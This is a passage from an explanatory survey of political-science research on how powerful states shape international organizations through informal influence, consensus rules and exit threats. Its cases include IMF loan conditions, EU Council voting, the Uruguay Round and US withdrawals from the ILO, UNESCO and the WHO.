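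Resentment of the United States was probably only part of the reason governments built up reserves. Countries that hold down their exchange rate to help their exporters also accumulate reserves, and some Asian governments had been shaken by how quickly foreign investors left in 1997. The decline in borrowing from the IMF didn't last. In 2009, during the global financial crisis, the members approved a tripling of the IMF's resources through credit lines from large members, without raising quotas. Reserves that are adequate in a calm year can be far too small in a panic, so the weaker members' outside option also changes with circumstances.

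*A Political Economy of International Organizations*, by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, also considers the organization's own staff. In its mathematical model, based mainly on the World Bank, a leading state cares only about a project's political value, other members care only about its value for development, and the staff want as many projects approved as possible.

When the staff aren't very good at judging projects, they can't convince the other members with their recommendations, so they need the leading state's votes and propose projects that suit it. Expert staff can win over the other members on a project's merits and no longer have to please the leading state, which may leave because membership is worth less to it. But if the staff are too inexpert, the other members are paying for poor projects and may leave. The organization keeps everyone only if its staff's expertise is somewhere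 in between. The model depends on the extreme assumption that the leading state gets nothing from good projects. Still, it shows how making an organization more competent can weaken the leading state's reason to stay, a problem that Stone's account leaves in the background.

### Loan conditions from 1992 to 2002

Stone tested the theory on the IMF's records of loan conditions for 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. The records cover 19 categories of conditions, such as limits on government borrowing, bank reform and privatization. Stone measured a programme's scope as the number of categories the IMF was checking at a given time, which averaged six. The main analysis has 2,794 observations, each from a date when a programme began, came up for review or was due a payment.

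Stone's theory predicts that the United States will intervene only for countries it considers important, only when they badly need the money, and to reduce conditions rather than add them. A friendly government that could manage without the loan has little reason to use up its influence in Washington. By contrast, if the United States simply ran the IMF, its influence should appear everywhere.

Stone measured a country's importance to the United States by how much US foreign aid it received. A country counted as vulnerable if it depended heavily on trade, spent much of its export income on debt payments or had a lot of debt due within a year. Stone measured the capacity of a government's institutions by counting the economic statistics it failed to report to the IMF.

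Among vulnerable countries with capable institutions, those that received one standard deviation more US aid had about a third fewer categories of conditions in their IMF programmes, or about two fewer for a programme with the average six. This difference appeared only in countries at least as vulnerable as the average borrower. In countries that received no US aid, vulnerability made no difference to the conditions.

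Among the least vulnerable countries with weak institutions, one standard deviation more aid went with about 20 percent more categories of conditions. Stone suggests that when the United States isn't intervening for a country it might protect later, the IMF's managers take the opportunity to set many conditions, which give them good grounds for stopping payments if the country doesn't comply. Few programmes in the data involved countries with such low vulnerability on every measure, so this second result is much less certain than the first.

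Stone also found that countries receiving US aid were 39 percent more likely to have a programme approved, whereas aid from other rich countries made no discernible difference.

The results show that governments keen to borrow got fewer conditions than reluctant ones, which counts against the popular view that the IMF imposes as much as it can on desperate borrowers. Democracies and coalition governments also got fewer conditions, which suggests that the staff adapted programmes to what a government could get through at home.

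The pattern is hard to explain by a general difference between aid recipients and other countries, such as better governance. That kind of difference should affect recipients' conditions all the time, not only when they are vulnerable. But an explanation that depends on vulnerability could still account for the pattern. For instance, if the United States sends a friendly country emergency money early in a crisis, the IMF may have a smaller problem to solve and need fewer conditions.

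The count of categories also doesn't measure how hard the conditions were. A programme with four severe conditions may be tougher than one with eight mild ones. The count leaves out reforms that the IMF required before approving a loan, so a borrower might have had fewer recorded conditions because it had already made more reforms.

The largest gap in the evidence for this theory is that the United States never left the IMF, and the data include no case in which the other members refused it and saw how it responded. The study is evidence that American interests affect loan terms, but it can't establish that the other members allow this because they fear losing the United States. They might not notice, or might not care enough about a particular loan to object. Or the staff might try to please the United States because its formal veto could hold up the next quota increase. Each of these would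 produce much the same pattern in the records.

### The United States or the large shareholders?

The main challenge to the conclusion about American influence is *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* (Copelovitch and Powers 2021), which points out that the United States can't approve a loan alone and that the IMF's other large shareholders often want the same thing. Between 1983 and 2003, the five largest shareholders tended to vote with the same borrowing countries at the UN, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 in how closely their votes matched the borrowers'. A loan that seems to reward a friend of the United States may equally reward a friend of Germany or Japan.

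They also doubt that UN votes, which many studies use to identify America's friends, are a good measure. A country gives up little by voting in the General Assembly, and its voting record depends on which resolutions come up that year. They therefore added two measures based on commitments, the treaties and the international organizations a country has joined. Their data cover up to 159 countries from 1974 to 2014, and their method compares each country with itself in other years.

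When distance from the United States was measured by UN votes, the familiar pattern held for new loans. A country that moved one standard deviation further away was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a programme. But countries further from the United States in their treaties were about 6 points more likely to start one, and their loans were about 60 percent larger. Closeness in organizational membership had no clear relationship with the likelihood of starting a programme or the size of the loan.

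The results for conditions were less damaging to Stone's argument. The table shows how a weighted count of conditions changes when a country is one standard deviation further from the United States, or from the average of the five largest shareholders.

| Measure of distance | From the United States | From the five largest shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 10 more | 5 more (not statistically significant) |
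| Treaties | 10 more | 12 more |
| Membership of organizations with enforcement powers | 26 more | 26 more |
| Membership of a wider set of organizations | 3 fewer (not significant) | 10 fewer (not significant) |

On three of the four measures, countries closer to the United States had fewer conditions, as Stone would expect. But on two of those three, closeness to the whole group predicted conditions about as well as closeness to the United States did.

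The critique of UN votes doesn't bear directly on Stone's 2008 study, which relied on aid and found that UN voting had no clear effect on conditions. Copelovitch and Powers didn't retest the aid result or check the theory's most distinctive prediction, that closeness matters more for vulnerable countries. Stone found that aid from other rich countries didn't affect approvals, which is some evidence that the United States matters separately, but the analysis of conditions has no equivalent check.

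The United States has stayed out of several major treaties that most of its allies have joined, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The treaty measure may therefore place some countries far from the United States because they resemble its closest allies, which could help explain why the results for new loans reverse.

The best evidence would come from cases in which the large shareholders disagreed. In 1989 Britain and Germany objected to enlarging a loan to Mexico, and the IMF postponed the increase despite strong American support. So the other large members can sometimes resist the United States. Copelovitch and Powers also looked for a general pattern by comparing how close the United States and the other four large shareholders were to each borrower, and mostly found none. In one analysis, though, loans were smaller when the borrower was distant from the United States and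 closer to the others. That would suggest the United States can shrink loans, which is nearer to an informal veto than to favouritism, but the result depended on the measure they used.

### Mexico in 1995

Copelovitch and Powers also disagree with Stone about what an outside option does. When Mexico's currency collapsed at the end of 1994, the United States wanted the IMF to make Mexico a large loan. European governments wanted a smaller one, with the United States paying more of the cost. Congress resisted a $40 billion rescue, and the Treasury could find only $20 billion without its approval. The IMF then approved the larger loan.

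In Stone's account, the United States got an exception because its stakes were high. Copelovitch and Powers think the other states agreed because the United States had shown that it couldn't rescue Mexico alone. If it could have, they would have been happy to let it pay. The ability to act alone would therefore have weakened its bargaining position, and the limits Congress imposed strengthened it.

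An outside option puts pressure on other members only if they would be worse off when a state uses it. Voeten's model of the Security Council assumes that the others dislike what the superpower would do without them, and Russia didn't want NATO to bomb Serbia. But the Europeans wanted the United States to bail out Mexico, so an American rescue wouldn't count as structural power under Stone's definition, which includes this requirement. The relevant threat would be that the United States might lose interest in the IMF, cut its support or do business elsewhere. There is little direct evidence about whether European governments worried about that in 1995.

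### More than one powerful state

Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, objects that Stone's argument depends on a single superpower and doesn't extend to other states. Verdier instead models governments of similar strength that make informal agreements, such as a shared promise to intercept illegal weapons shipments. Since the promise isn't legally binding, either side can stop cooperating without notice. A government that would keep its word can't tell beforehand whether its partner will, because informal agreements are so easy to join that joining doesn't reveal a government's intentions.

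A government that can switch partners loses only a little to an unreliable one before moving on, instead of risking indefinite exploitation. Informal cooperation can therefore survive if the temptation to cheat is mild and everyone has other partners available. Verdier argues that this fits the history of security agreements. Great powers used informal ones more freely when alliances were loose, as in the Concert of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars and again after the Cold War.

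Verdier, however, uses "outside option" to mean another partner and "informal governance" to mean a loose agreement with little legal force. Stone uses "informal governance" to mean a way around the formal rules of an existing organization. Both accounts could be right, in which case an outside option can protect equals from being cheated and can also let a dominant state override rules that bind everyone else.

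Stone considers organizations with several strong members, including the European Union, where France and Germany negotiate informal influence with other large states. Kleine, who studied EU lawmaking, doubts that power explains the informal practices there. Stone expects informal control to become harder to sustain as more states are able to use it. In the earlier example, ordinary members with an outside option worth 0.5 would accept one leading state taking control of a tenth of the decisions. If three states each did so, 30 percent of decisions would escape the rules, and the ordinary members would do better to leave. The members then have to settle for shallow cooperation or adopt more formal and transparent rules. The EU adopted such rules in the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty of 1991.

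Stone expected the United States to show more restraint at the IMF as its share of the world economy declined and countries such as China and India gained weight. Recent American statements have not been especially restrained. In October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the IMF to speak out about the trade and currency policies behind global imbalances or "risk being sidelined", according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He also said that the United States remained committed to a strong IMF. Bessent made the demand in a public statement to the committee that advises the IMF on policy, and it concerned the IMF's general priorities, not a favour for a particular borrower. Stone's theory is mainly about pressure that leaves less of a public record.

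## Why do bodies with majority rules so often decide by consensus?

The IMF's Executive Board can approve a loan by a simple majority, but it almost always acts unanimously. Other organizations with majority rules also tend to decide by consensus. Ministers in the Council of the European Union overruled a minority in only about 10 percent of cases between 2004 and 2006, according to Kleine's *Informal Governance in the European Union* (2013). The World Trade Organization's founding agreement provides for votes when members can't reach consensus, but consensus dominates in practice, according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005).

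One explanation is that a vote is of little use if the losers won't comply with it.

### What an outvoted member stands to lose

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli model an organization whose members repeatedly decide whether to act together. In the basic version, the action works only if every member takes part. If one member of a customs union doesn't raise its external tariff with the others, for example, imports can enter the union through that member. Each time, a member either gains or loses from the action, and only that member knows which. The members vote, and then each decides whether to go along with the result.

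Suppose there are three members. Whenever they act, each member in favour gains 4 and each member against loses 4. On any issue, each is equally likely to be for or against, whatever the others think. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.

| Members in favour | Probability | Average result per member under majority rule | Under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/8 | 4 | 4 |
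| Two | 3/8 | 1.33 | 0 |
| One or none | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Majority rule is worth an average of 1 per decision to each member, and unanimity is worth 0.5, so all three members prefer majority rule before they know which side of future issues they will be on.

But a member that loses a vote has to give up 4 to comply. If it refuses, the action fails, and in the model the others stop cooperating, so everyone gets 0 from then on. Whether it complies depends on how much it values future decisions. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of the next decision relative to the same decision today. All future decisions together are then worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) times the value of one. If *c* is the loss from complying and *U* is the average value of a decision, the outvoted member complies when

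*c* ≤ *U* × δ/(1 − δ).

The member accepts a loss of 4 when δ is 0.9, because the future is then worth 9, but refuses when δ is 0.75 and the future is worth only 3. The threshold is 0.8. A government has a low δ if it expects to lose office soon or if the organization rarely makes decisions.

Maggi and Morelli show that, below the line, unanimity is the best rule the members can sustain, because it never requires a member to act against its own interest. They also find that a compromise, such as a three-quarters majority, doesn't help. Members lose votes less often, but a member that loses still has to give up 4, and its membership is worth less than under the best majority rule.

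These results concern the rule that founders would choose. If a treaty already prescribes majority voting, the same condition gives a member an informal veto on any issue where it would lose more by complying than it would gain from the organization's future. If the others expect it not to comply, they gain nothing by outvoting it, so it doesn't have to leave or threaten to.

The veto is most likely on issues with high stakes. With δ at 0.9, the member that accepts a loss of 4 would refuse a loss of 12. Maggi and Morelli conclude that an organization may do best to decide sensitive issues by unanimity and technical ones by majority. The European Union, for example, requires unanimity on foreign policy.

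Majority rule is easier to sustain among members that tend to agree, even though unanimity also works better in a like-minded group. Agreement makes membership more valuable, so a member has more to lose by defying a vote. If all three members agreed on half of the issues, *U* would rise from 1 to 1.5. The future would then be worth 4.5 even with δ at 0.75, and the outvoted member would comply.

Compensating the losers also helps, but the winners may be unwilling to pay once they have got what they wanted, and a member that favours the action may vote against it to collect the compensation.

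The threat to end all cooperation is a weak point in the model, because carrying it out would also hurt the members making it. If they went back to unanimity instead, a member that defied a vote would lose 0.5 per decision rather than 1. With δ at 0.9, its future loss would be 4.5, barely enough to make it comply. Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion as a more believable punishment, since the remaining members could keep cooperating. But that assumes they can manage without the member they expel.

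Outside options also affect whether members comply. Suppose one of the three could get 0.6 per decision on its own. It would then lose only 0.4 per decision if it lost its membership, or 3.6 in all with δ at 0.9, so it would refuse to give up 4 while the other two would still comply. Maggi and Morelli suspect, but don't prove, that the best rule in such a case would give a veto only to the stronger members. In a later model, *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020), the best arrangement that members will obey is equivalent to weighted voting, and in some cases the weights resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations.

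Refusing to take part gives a member much less influence when the others can go ahead without it. In another version of the model, the action is worthwhile even if some members stay out, and those in favour act without the objectors, as EU members did when they adopted the euro without Britain.

### The empty chair

Maggi and Morelli's model implies that organizations may move from unanimity to majority rule as they grow, but not back. In 1965, France tried to move the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, toward unanimity.

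The Community's founding treaty allowed its six members to decide some matters by qualified majority, a supermajority of weighted votes, and extended this to more subjects from 1 January 1966. In 1965 Walter Hallstein, head of the Commission, the Community's executive, presented a plan to the European Parliament before consulting the governments. The plan tied funding for the common farm policy, which France wanted, to greater powers for the Parliament, which France's president, Charles de Gaulle, opposed. That June, de Gaulle withdrew France's senior representatives from the Council of Ministers and kept them away for about six months. He demanded that a state be able to veto any decision when it considered its very important interests at stake.

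During the "empty chair" crisis, France refused to take part in the Community but did not withdraw from it. How much bargaining power this gave France is disputed. Golub and Ovádek (2024) argue in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* that France could not credibly threaten to leave and could not bully the others into giving up majority voting. French farmers stood to gain a great deal from the common farm policy, and in December 1965, with farm organizations campaigning against him, de Gaulle failed to win the presidential election in the first round.

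In the Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966, the six governments of the European Economic Community agreed that when a majority could decide but very important interests were at stake, ministers would try for a reasonable time to find a solution acceptable to all. France added that discussion must then continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not give France this veto, and the six recorded that they disagreed about what to do if ministers could not reach full agreement.

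Kleine's archival research shows that governments avoided outvoting one another well before the crisis, although many historians hold that this document paralysed the Community for almost twenty years. By 1965, majority voting applied to 88 treaty provisions, but in the Community's first eight years ministers adopted only four to ten of more than 500 decisions against a minority. During the crisis, the German foreign ministry described the usual practice: "We simply usually negotiate until we have reached consensus."

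All six governments agreed that a majority shouldn't override a country's important interests. They disagreed about whether to write this down and who would judge whether such interests were at stake. France wanted each government to decide for itself, while the others wanted a collective judgment. The Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, warned that a written veto would make it harder for governments to resist pressure at home, because every interest group would demand that they use it.

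Luns's worry is close to the central idea of Kleine's theory. When governments make a law together, they can't always foresee who will bear its burden. A group that suddenly faces heavy losses may press its government to defy the law, and open defiance would make every member less confident that the others will keep their commitments. So the members make an exception for that government, which protects both it and the organization.

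Kleine's example is a 2007 Commission proposal on the definition of wine, which would have stopped producers in the German state of Hesse from calling their traditional apple wine "wine". The proposal came out during a hard-fought state election campaign, and German politicians competed to denounce it. The Council could have outvoted Germany, but it sent the matter to a committee of government representatives, which gave way without asking for anything in return.

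If governments could get concessions just by asking, every government would claim to be in trouble. Kleine argues that members therefore rely on the government holding the Council's presidency, which changes every six months, to judge whether a claim is genuine. That government has an interest in keeping the Community working and usually has little to gain from the particular concession.

Germany is one of the Union's largest states, so the apple wine case is equally consistent with the members deferring to power. Stone takes that view of the Council's habit of consensus, arguing that consensus suited powerful countries because it moved decisions into private bargaining, where they had the most leverage.

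Kleine tests the two views by comparing farm policy with other subjects. France was known to care intensely about agriculture, so if consensus mainly protected the powerful, it should have been strongest there. Kleine expects it to be weaker there, because guaranteed prices and subsidies shielded farmers from sudden losses, which made their protests easier to predict and left less need for exceptions.

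The voting record supports Kleine's account. Ministers have held most of their votes on agriculture, where they adopt about one law in three against explicit dissent. In 1982 ministers outvoted Britain on farm prices, although Britain said its very important interests were at stake, so being a large state wasn't enough to block the decision. Still, agriculture is only one policy area, and it differs from the others in more than its protection of producers. For example, ministers had to set farm prices every year, so they couldn't let a disagreement drag on as they could elsewhere.

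Voting rules can also affect decisions when votes are rare. Golub and Ovádek compare them to nuclear weapons, whose effect nobody would measure by counting detonations. They studied 1,616 Commission proposals from 1973 to 1976, about 70 percent of which fell under majority rules. Among proposals that had been waiting for three months, those under majority rules were about 70 percent more likely to pass at any given moment than those under unanimity. Among proposals that had been waiting for a year, they were more than twice as likely. If consensus had turned every majority rule into unanimity, the two groups should have moved at the same speed.

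In December 1974 the heads of government announced that they would stop requiring unanimous consent for every decision. Golub and Ovádek found no change afterwards because, they argue, majority rules had been working all along. In a review before the summit, the Commission had found only five proposals that veto threats were improperly blocking.

However, the founders may have reserved unanimity for the subjects where they expected the most conflict. Proposals on those subjects would then have moved more slowly even if nobody had been thinking about a vote.

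A 1975 case shows how a looming vote might produce consensus. The Commission proposed lower tariffs on 31 farm and fish products, and Ireland was alone in opposing several of the cuts on fish. A Commission official reported that the prospect of a vote had "served to expedite agreement". Ireland gave way on fresh salmon, salted salmon and crawfish tails. In return, it got higher tariffs on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed.

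But the Council eventually adopted the measure under a different treaty article, which almost always required unanimity. In those years it did the same with 19 of the 21 farm tariff proposals that the Commission had based on an article allowing majority votes. The looming vote may therefore have influenced Ireland's concessions less than the official believed, and a formal veto may partly explain the gains Ireland kept.

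Both accounts could be right about different decisions. On most matters, a government that expects to lose will settle for a few concessions. On the rare matters that would cause it serious trouble at home, the others will hold back from outvoting it. Häge, in *Bargaining power in informal decision-making in the Council of the European Union*, found that a position was more likely to enter the final agreement when more governments supported it, which suggests that the number of supporters matters even without a vote.

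### Closing the Uruguay Round

Trade negotiators also work by consensus, but strong states found a way to make refusal unattractive in trade talks. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that governed world trade before the WTO, provided for votes and didn't mention consensus. Its members still came to decide by consensus, which in the WTO means that no member present formally objects.

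On paper, consensus makes the smallest country the equal of the largest. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, calls it "organized hypocrisy". Steinberg distinguishes law-based bargaining, in which states rely on their rights under the rules, from power-based bargaining, in which they use advantages the rules don't give them, such as the size of their markets. Governments opened rounds of trade talks with law-based bargaining and closed them with power-based bargaining. The United States and the European Community dominated the agenda in between.

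Strong states had reasons to keep the consensus rule. Developing countries came to outnumber them and could have used a vote to impose obligations on them. By Maggi and Morelli's reasoning, the United States might have ignored such a vote. Steinberg adds that powerful states learned from consensus procedures what others wanted, and used this information when they set the agenda.

The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, covered subjects that earlier agreements had barely touched, including services and patents. Many developing countries objected to the new obligations, particularly on intellectual property. In the previous round, governments could choose which side agreements to sign. If that choice had remained, the objectors could have declined the new obligations and kept their existing GATT rights, including access to American and European markets on the same terms as other members.

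In 1990, US trade officials devised a plan that they privately called "the power play". A single package would contain every agreement and bind all members of a new organization. The United States and the European Community would join the organization and then withdraw from the old GATT, which would end their obligations to any country that stayed behind. That October, European negotiators agreed to back the plan.

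Suppose a developing country valued the old GATT at 5, the new package at 3, and being left outside, with no guaranteed access to the two largest markets, at 1. While the old GATT was available, the country would refuse the package. Once the United States and the European Community were going to leave the old GATT, the country had to choose between 3 and 1, so it signed. The decision was recorded as a consensus, although the country ended up worse off than before. Unanimous consent guarantees only that every member prefers the agreement to its fallback, and here two members could change the others' fallback.

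Neither the United States nor Europe could have done this as easily alone. If only the United States had left the old treaty, the objectors would have kept their access to Europe. Together, they could keep most of the old treaty's benefits by giving each other the same rights in the new one, which made their threat to leave credible.

In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber describes "go-it-alone power," which a group of states has when it can proceed without the others. Such a group doesn't need to threaten or pay the other states to join. By going ahead, it removes the status quo they would have preferred to keep, and they join because staying out is now worse than joining. One of Gruber's examples is Mexico, which joined a North American trade agreement after Canada and the United States had made one. On Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred no such agreement.

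The evidence on American and European tactics in the Uruguay Round is stronger than the evidence on how much difference those tactics made. Some developing countries had begun opening their economies for their own reasons, and the package also promised to phase out quotas on their textile exports. These countries might have signed even if the old GATT had survived. The tactics would have mattered most to governments that valued the old GATT and expected little benefit from the new agreement.

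In the Uruguay Round, states pushed a change through, as in Voeten's model of the Security Council. In the European cases, governments more often used the prospect of trouble to stop or soften a decision. Consensus allowed both, because the result depended on what each side could do if the other refused.

### What a record of consensus can prove

A recorded consensus may reflect real agreement or an informal veto. It may also reflect a defeat, because an objector that knows it would lose may drop its opposition. Books and Ideas describes this practice in the EU Council, where governments facing defeat join an apparent consensus so that nobody looks like the loser. Counting unanimous decisions therefore can't show whether minorities got their way or gave in.

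Comparing the first draft with the final text is more informative. In the 1975 tariff case, the Council's regulation departed from the Commission's proposal on four of the 31 products. Archives that record each government's position can show who asked for such changes. Here they firmly link two of the changes to Ireland and a third to Italy, and Ireland probably had a role in the fourth. But this method can miss earlier concessions, because an official may already have softened the first draft to avoid a fight.

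Golub and Ovádek offer a different kind of evidence by comparing how quickly proposals passed under each voting rule. This let them look for the influence of a possible vote even when none was held. Their data cover only proposals that the Commission made, so the data omit any measure that officials never drafted because they expected a government to defy it.

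## When does a majority let the objector go?

The governments of the European Community often softened a law to spare one member trouble at home. At other times they told the objector they would go ahead without it. Britain's partners treated it both ways between 1974 and 1986, so its case helps explain when the possibility of leaving strengthens an objector and when it weakens it.

### A game of exits and vetoes

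Slapin models two states negotiating over how far to integrate, on a line from 0 (the status quo) to 1. The laggard wants only a little integration, say 0.2, and the integrator wants 0.9. As in Voeten's model, a state's loss on policy is the distance between the result and what it wants.

If the laggard has a veto, it will accept nothing beyond 0.4, which is as far from its own preference as the status quo is. If it has no veto and stays anyway, the integrator gets 0.9. If the laggard leaves, each state follows its own preferred policy, but the break-up harms both, for instance in their reputations. The laggard loses *e* from the break-up and the integrator loses *d*.

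| Outcome | Integrator's loss | Laggard's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard gets a veto and stays (policy 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Laggard stays without a veto (policy 0.9) | 0 | 0.7 |
| Laggard leaves | *d* | *e* |

The integrator proposes 0.9, and the laggard either accepts or demands a veto. If it demands a veto, the integrator can back down or stand firm, and the laggard then decides whether to stay. The laggard will leave if the integrator stands firm and *e* is below 0.7, and it will stay if the integrator backs down and *e* is above 0.2.

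| Laggard's cost *e* | Integrator's cost *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Any | Laggard leaves, even if it could have a veto |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Above 0.5 | Threat to leave wins a veto |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Below 0.5 | Integrator stands firm and laggard leaves |
| Above 0.7 | Any | Laggard accepts 0.9 |

A laggard with a poor exit option does worse here than in an organization that nobody could leave. There it would have a veto and lose 0.2, but here it loses 0.7. In this case the option to leave helps the other side, which can offer its own terms and let the laggard leave if it refuses. Much of the literature instead treats an exit option as a source of power.

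The game probably exaggerates how often states part, because the integrator can offer only 0.4 or 0.9. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3. In the table, the laggard leaves, although both states would prefer any policy between 0.6 and 0.7 to a break-up. If they could agree on any policy, they would part only when *e* and *d* added up to less than 0.7, the distance between what the two states want. In that case, a majority would let an objector go when they disagree a great deal and neither would lose much from a break-up.

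### Britain and its partners

Britain joined the Community in January 1973. A year later Harold Wilson's Labour Party won an election on a promise to renegotiate the terms, and its manifesto warned that if the talks failed, "we shall not regard the Treaty obligations as binding upon us." The other members made concessions, and in 1975 British voters voted two to one to stay.

Britain's threat to leave under Wilson seems to have worked, but it won only small concessions. The threat was believable because many British voters and politicians wanted to leave, and the departure of a large new member would have embarrassed the others. The main concession, a mechanism for correcting Britain's budget payments, brought it little or no money. The other governments may have seen that Wilson mostly needed something to show voters.

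In 1978 France and Germany were planning the European Monetary System, which would limit movements between members' exchange rates. When Britain threatened to stay out, they replied that they would exclude it unless it backed down. Slapin follows a 1994 study by Gerald Schneider and Lars-Erik Cederman, who argue that Britain's threat was no longer credible. But the system began in 1979 with Britain outside its exchange-rate mechanism, so it's at least as likely that the others believed the threat and didn't much mind, because they could stabilize their currencies against each other without the pound.

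The Single European Act of 1986 extended majority voting to most of the laws needed for a single market. Margaret Thatcher, by then prime minister, resisted the change, but Slapin reports that she accepted it after France and Germany threatened to make the treaty without Britain. That fits the last row of the table, since a British government would have considered exclusion from the single market very damaging. But Thatcher also wanted the single market, and other countries could have used their vetoes to protect their industries from it. She may have agreed partly because majority voting served British aims.

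Thatcher did much better in 1984 by staying in and obstructing. She blocked Community business until the other members agreed to refund about two-thirds of Britain's net payments. They had discussed a "two-speed Europe" that would have left Britain on the sidelines, and Slapin asks why they didn't choose it. In another version of the game, the integrator can offer a permanent veto, which is attractive to an integrator that expects to be the laggard on some later issue. Germany might have wanted a veto to protect itself in a monetary union, and France might have wanted one to defend farm subsidies once Spain joined.

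Slapin infers these motives from the two countries' situations and doesn't document them. A simpler explanation is that Britain had a formal veto over a higher limit on the Community's revenue, which the others urgently wanted. The Community was running out of money in 1984 and needed every member's consent to raise the limit.

### Why a fairly good alternative can hurt everyone

Slapin's laggard suffers when leaving would harm it greatly. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) shows that a state can also suffer when leaving is quite attractive. Its model concerns federations, but it fits any union without an outside enforcer.

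Every member benefits when the others follow the rules but would rather not follow them itself. Members can't see exactly who is shirking. When the signs of shirking are bad enough, they all retaliate by complying less for a while, and fear of this limits shirking. In Bednar's numerical example with three governments, each holds back one-ninth of its full contribution when it would lose 2 from the punishment. By the same formula, each would hold back two-ninths if it would lose only 1.

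An outside option limits how severe a punishment can be, because a member facing punishment will compare it with leaving. Suppose, for illustration, that membership is worth 100 in normal times and 60 when a punishment starts. Bednar assumes that all members have the same outside option.

| Value of leaving | What happens | Value of the union in normal times, or of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nothing changes | 100 |
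| 70 | Members soften the punishment, and shirking increases | 90 |
| 80 | No punishment is both mild enough to keep members in and harsh enough to work, so the union fails | 80 |
| 110 | Members leave and gain | 110 |

Only the last outside option benefits the states that have it. When the option is worth 80, everyone ends up with 80 instead of the 100 they could have had. The union has to be better than the alternative even at the union's worst moment, not just on average.

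If one member has a much better alternative than the rest, the others may be able to keep it only by enforcing the rules gently against everybody. They may then prefer a smaller union with stricter rules. This argument goes beyond Bednar's symmetric model, but it gives a majority a reason to let even a useful member leave.

### When the United States lost the vote

In the 1970s the United States had better outside options than almost any other state, but it repeatedly lost votes in the United Nations General Assembly, where it could no longer count on a majority as former colonies joined. In October 1971 the Assembly gave China's seat to the Communist government in Beijing and expelled Taiwan's representatives, despite strong American opposition. The United States stayed, but Congress insisted on paying less, and in 1972 the Assembly agreed to lower the maximum share of the budget that any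 member pays to 25 percent. The US share had been 31.5 percent.

The United States first voted against a World Bank loan in 1971, when it opposed one to Guyana. McWard's working paper *Formalizing Informality* reports that by 1981 the United States had voted against 112 loans because of the borrowers' human rights records, and that the Bank approved all 112. Congress had ordered US representatives to cast many of these votes, and nobody expected the United States to leave the Bank over them, so the other members could safely ignore them.

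The majority had to take a threat to the World Bank's money more seriously. In 1978 the Bank approved a $60 million loan to Vietnam over American objections. The United States largely got its way the next year, when Congress was threatening to restrict the US contribution and the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, promised in writing that there would be no new loans to Vietnam in the coming year.

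The International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and trade unions set labour standards together, went further and lost the United States for a time. In June 1975 its conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the US delegates walked out. That November the United States gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. It complained that the employer and worker delegates from Communist countries really represented their governments, and that the ILO condemned some countries without investigation and ignored abuses in others.

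Lost votes were thus a large part of the reason for the threat, but domestic politics decided whether the United States would carry it out. President Carter's advisers disagreed, and the main American trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, pressed him to leave the ILO. The United States left in November 1977. The ILO lost a quarter of its regular budget and cut its spending by about a fifth.

Over the next two years the ILO examined complaints about trade union rights in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, and adopted secret ballots for some votes. Carter cited changes like these when the United States returned in February 1980. But the PLO kept the observer status that had prompted the American notice. This is probably the best example of a US exit that won changes, although the return also restored American influence in a body where the Soviet Union remained active.

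### UNESCO and Palestine

The United States had already left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, once before the dispute over Palestine. It gave notice in 1983, complaining of waste and politicization, and rejoined in 2003. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States recognized that UNESCO had cut its budget and improved its hiring, but also wanted international support for its policy on Iraq and terrorism.

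On 31 October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. US laws from the early 1990s prohibited funding for any UN agency that did this, and the other governments knew about the laws before they voted. The United States stopped paying at once. UNESCO lost 22 percent of its regular budget, froze hiring and cut programmes.

A similar threat had worked in 1989. When the PLO applied to join the World Health Organization (WHO), the US secretary of state, James Baker, said he would recommend ending American contributions to any organization that upgraded its status, and the WHO's members postponed the application. The 2011 threat was more certain, because the law left the president no choice, but it failed. Many governments had already recognized Palestine and would have found it awkward to vote no. The loss of American money fell on nearly 200 members and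 on an institution whose work most voters hardly noticed.

The vote may still have protected other agencies from the same dispute. Within weeks, the Palestinian foreign minister said that Palestine would not apply to further UN agencies for the time being. Palestine joined the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, in 2018, but the United States had left that agency more than twenty years earlier and so had no contribution to withdraw.

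UNESCO kept Palestine as a member. The United States announced its departure in 2017, citing anti-Israel bias at UNESCO, its own unpaid dues and the need for reform, and left at the end of 2018. In 2022 Congress allowed funding to resume, and the United States rejoined the next year, partly to keep China from gaining influence in its absence. In July 2025 the Trump administration gave notice of a third withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. It objected both to Palestine's membership and to UNESCO's social and cultural programmes.

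The United States had less leverage over UNESCO each time it moved to leave. By 2025 it supplied about 8 percent of the agency's total funding, according to UNESCO. Other governments and donors had learned to manage without the United States, and they had no reason to expect a concession to keep it in past the next change of president.

### Leaving without losing a vote

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, mostly because of domestic politics and not in response to a recent vote. The president's order complained about the WHO's response to Covid-19, its failure to reform and the size of American payments compared with China's. President Trump had also given notice in 2020, but his successor cancelled it before it took effect. The other members had no resolution they could repeal to prevent the withdrawal.

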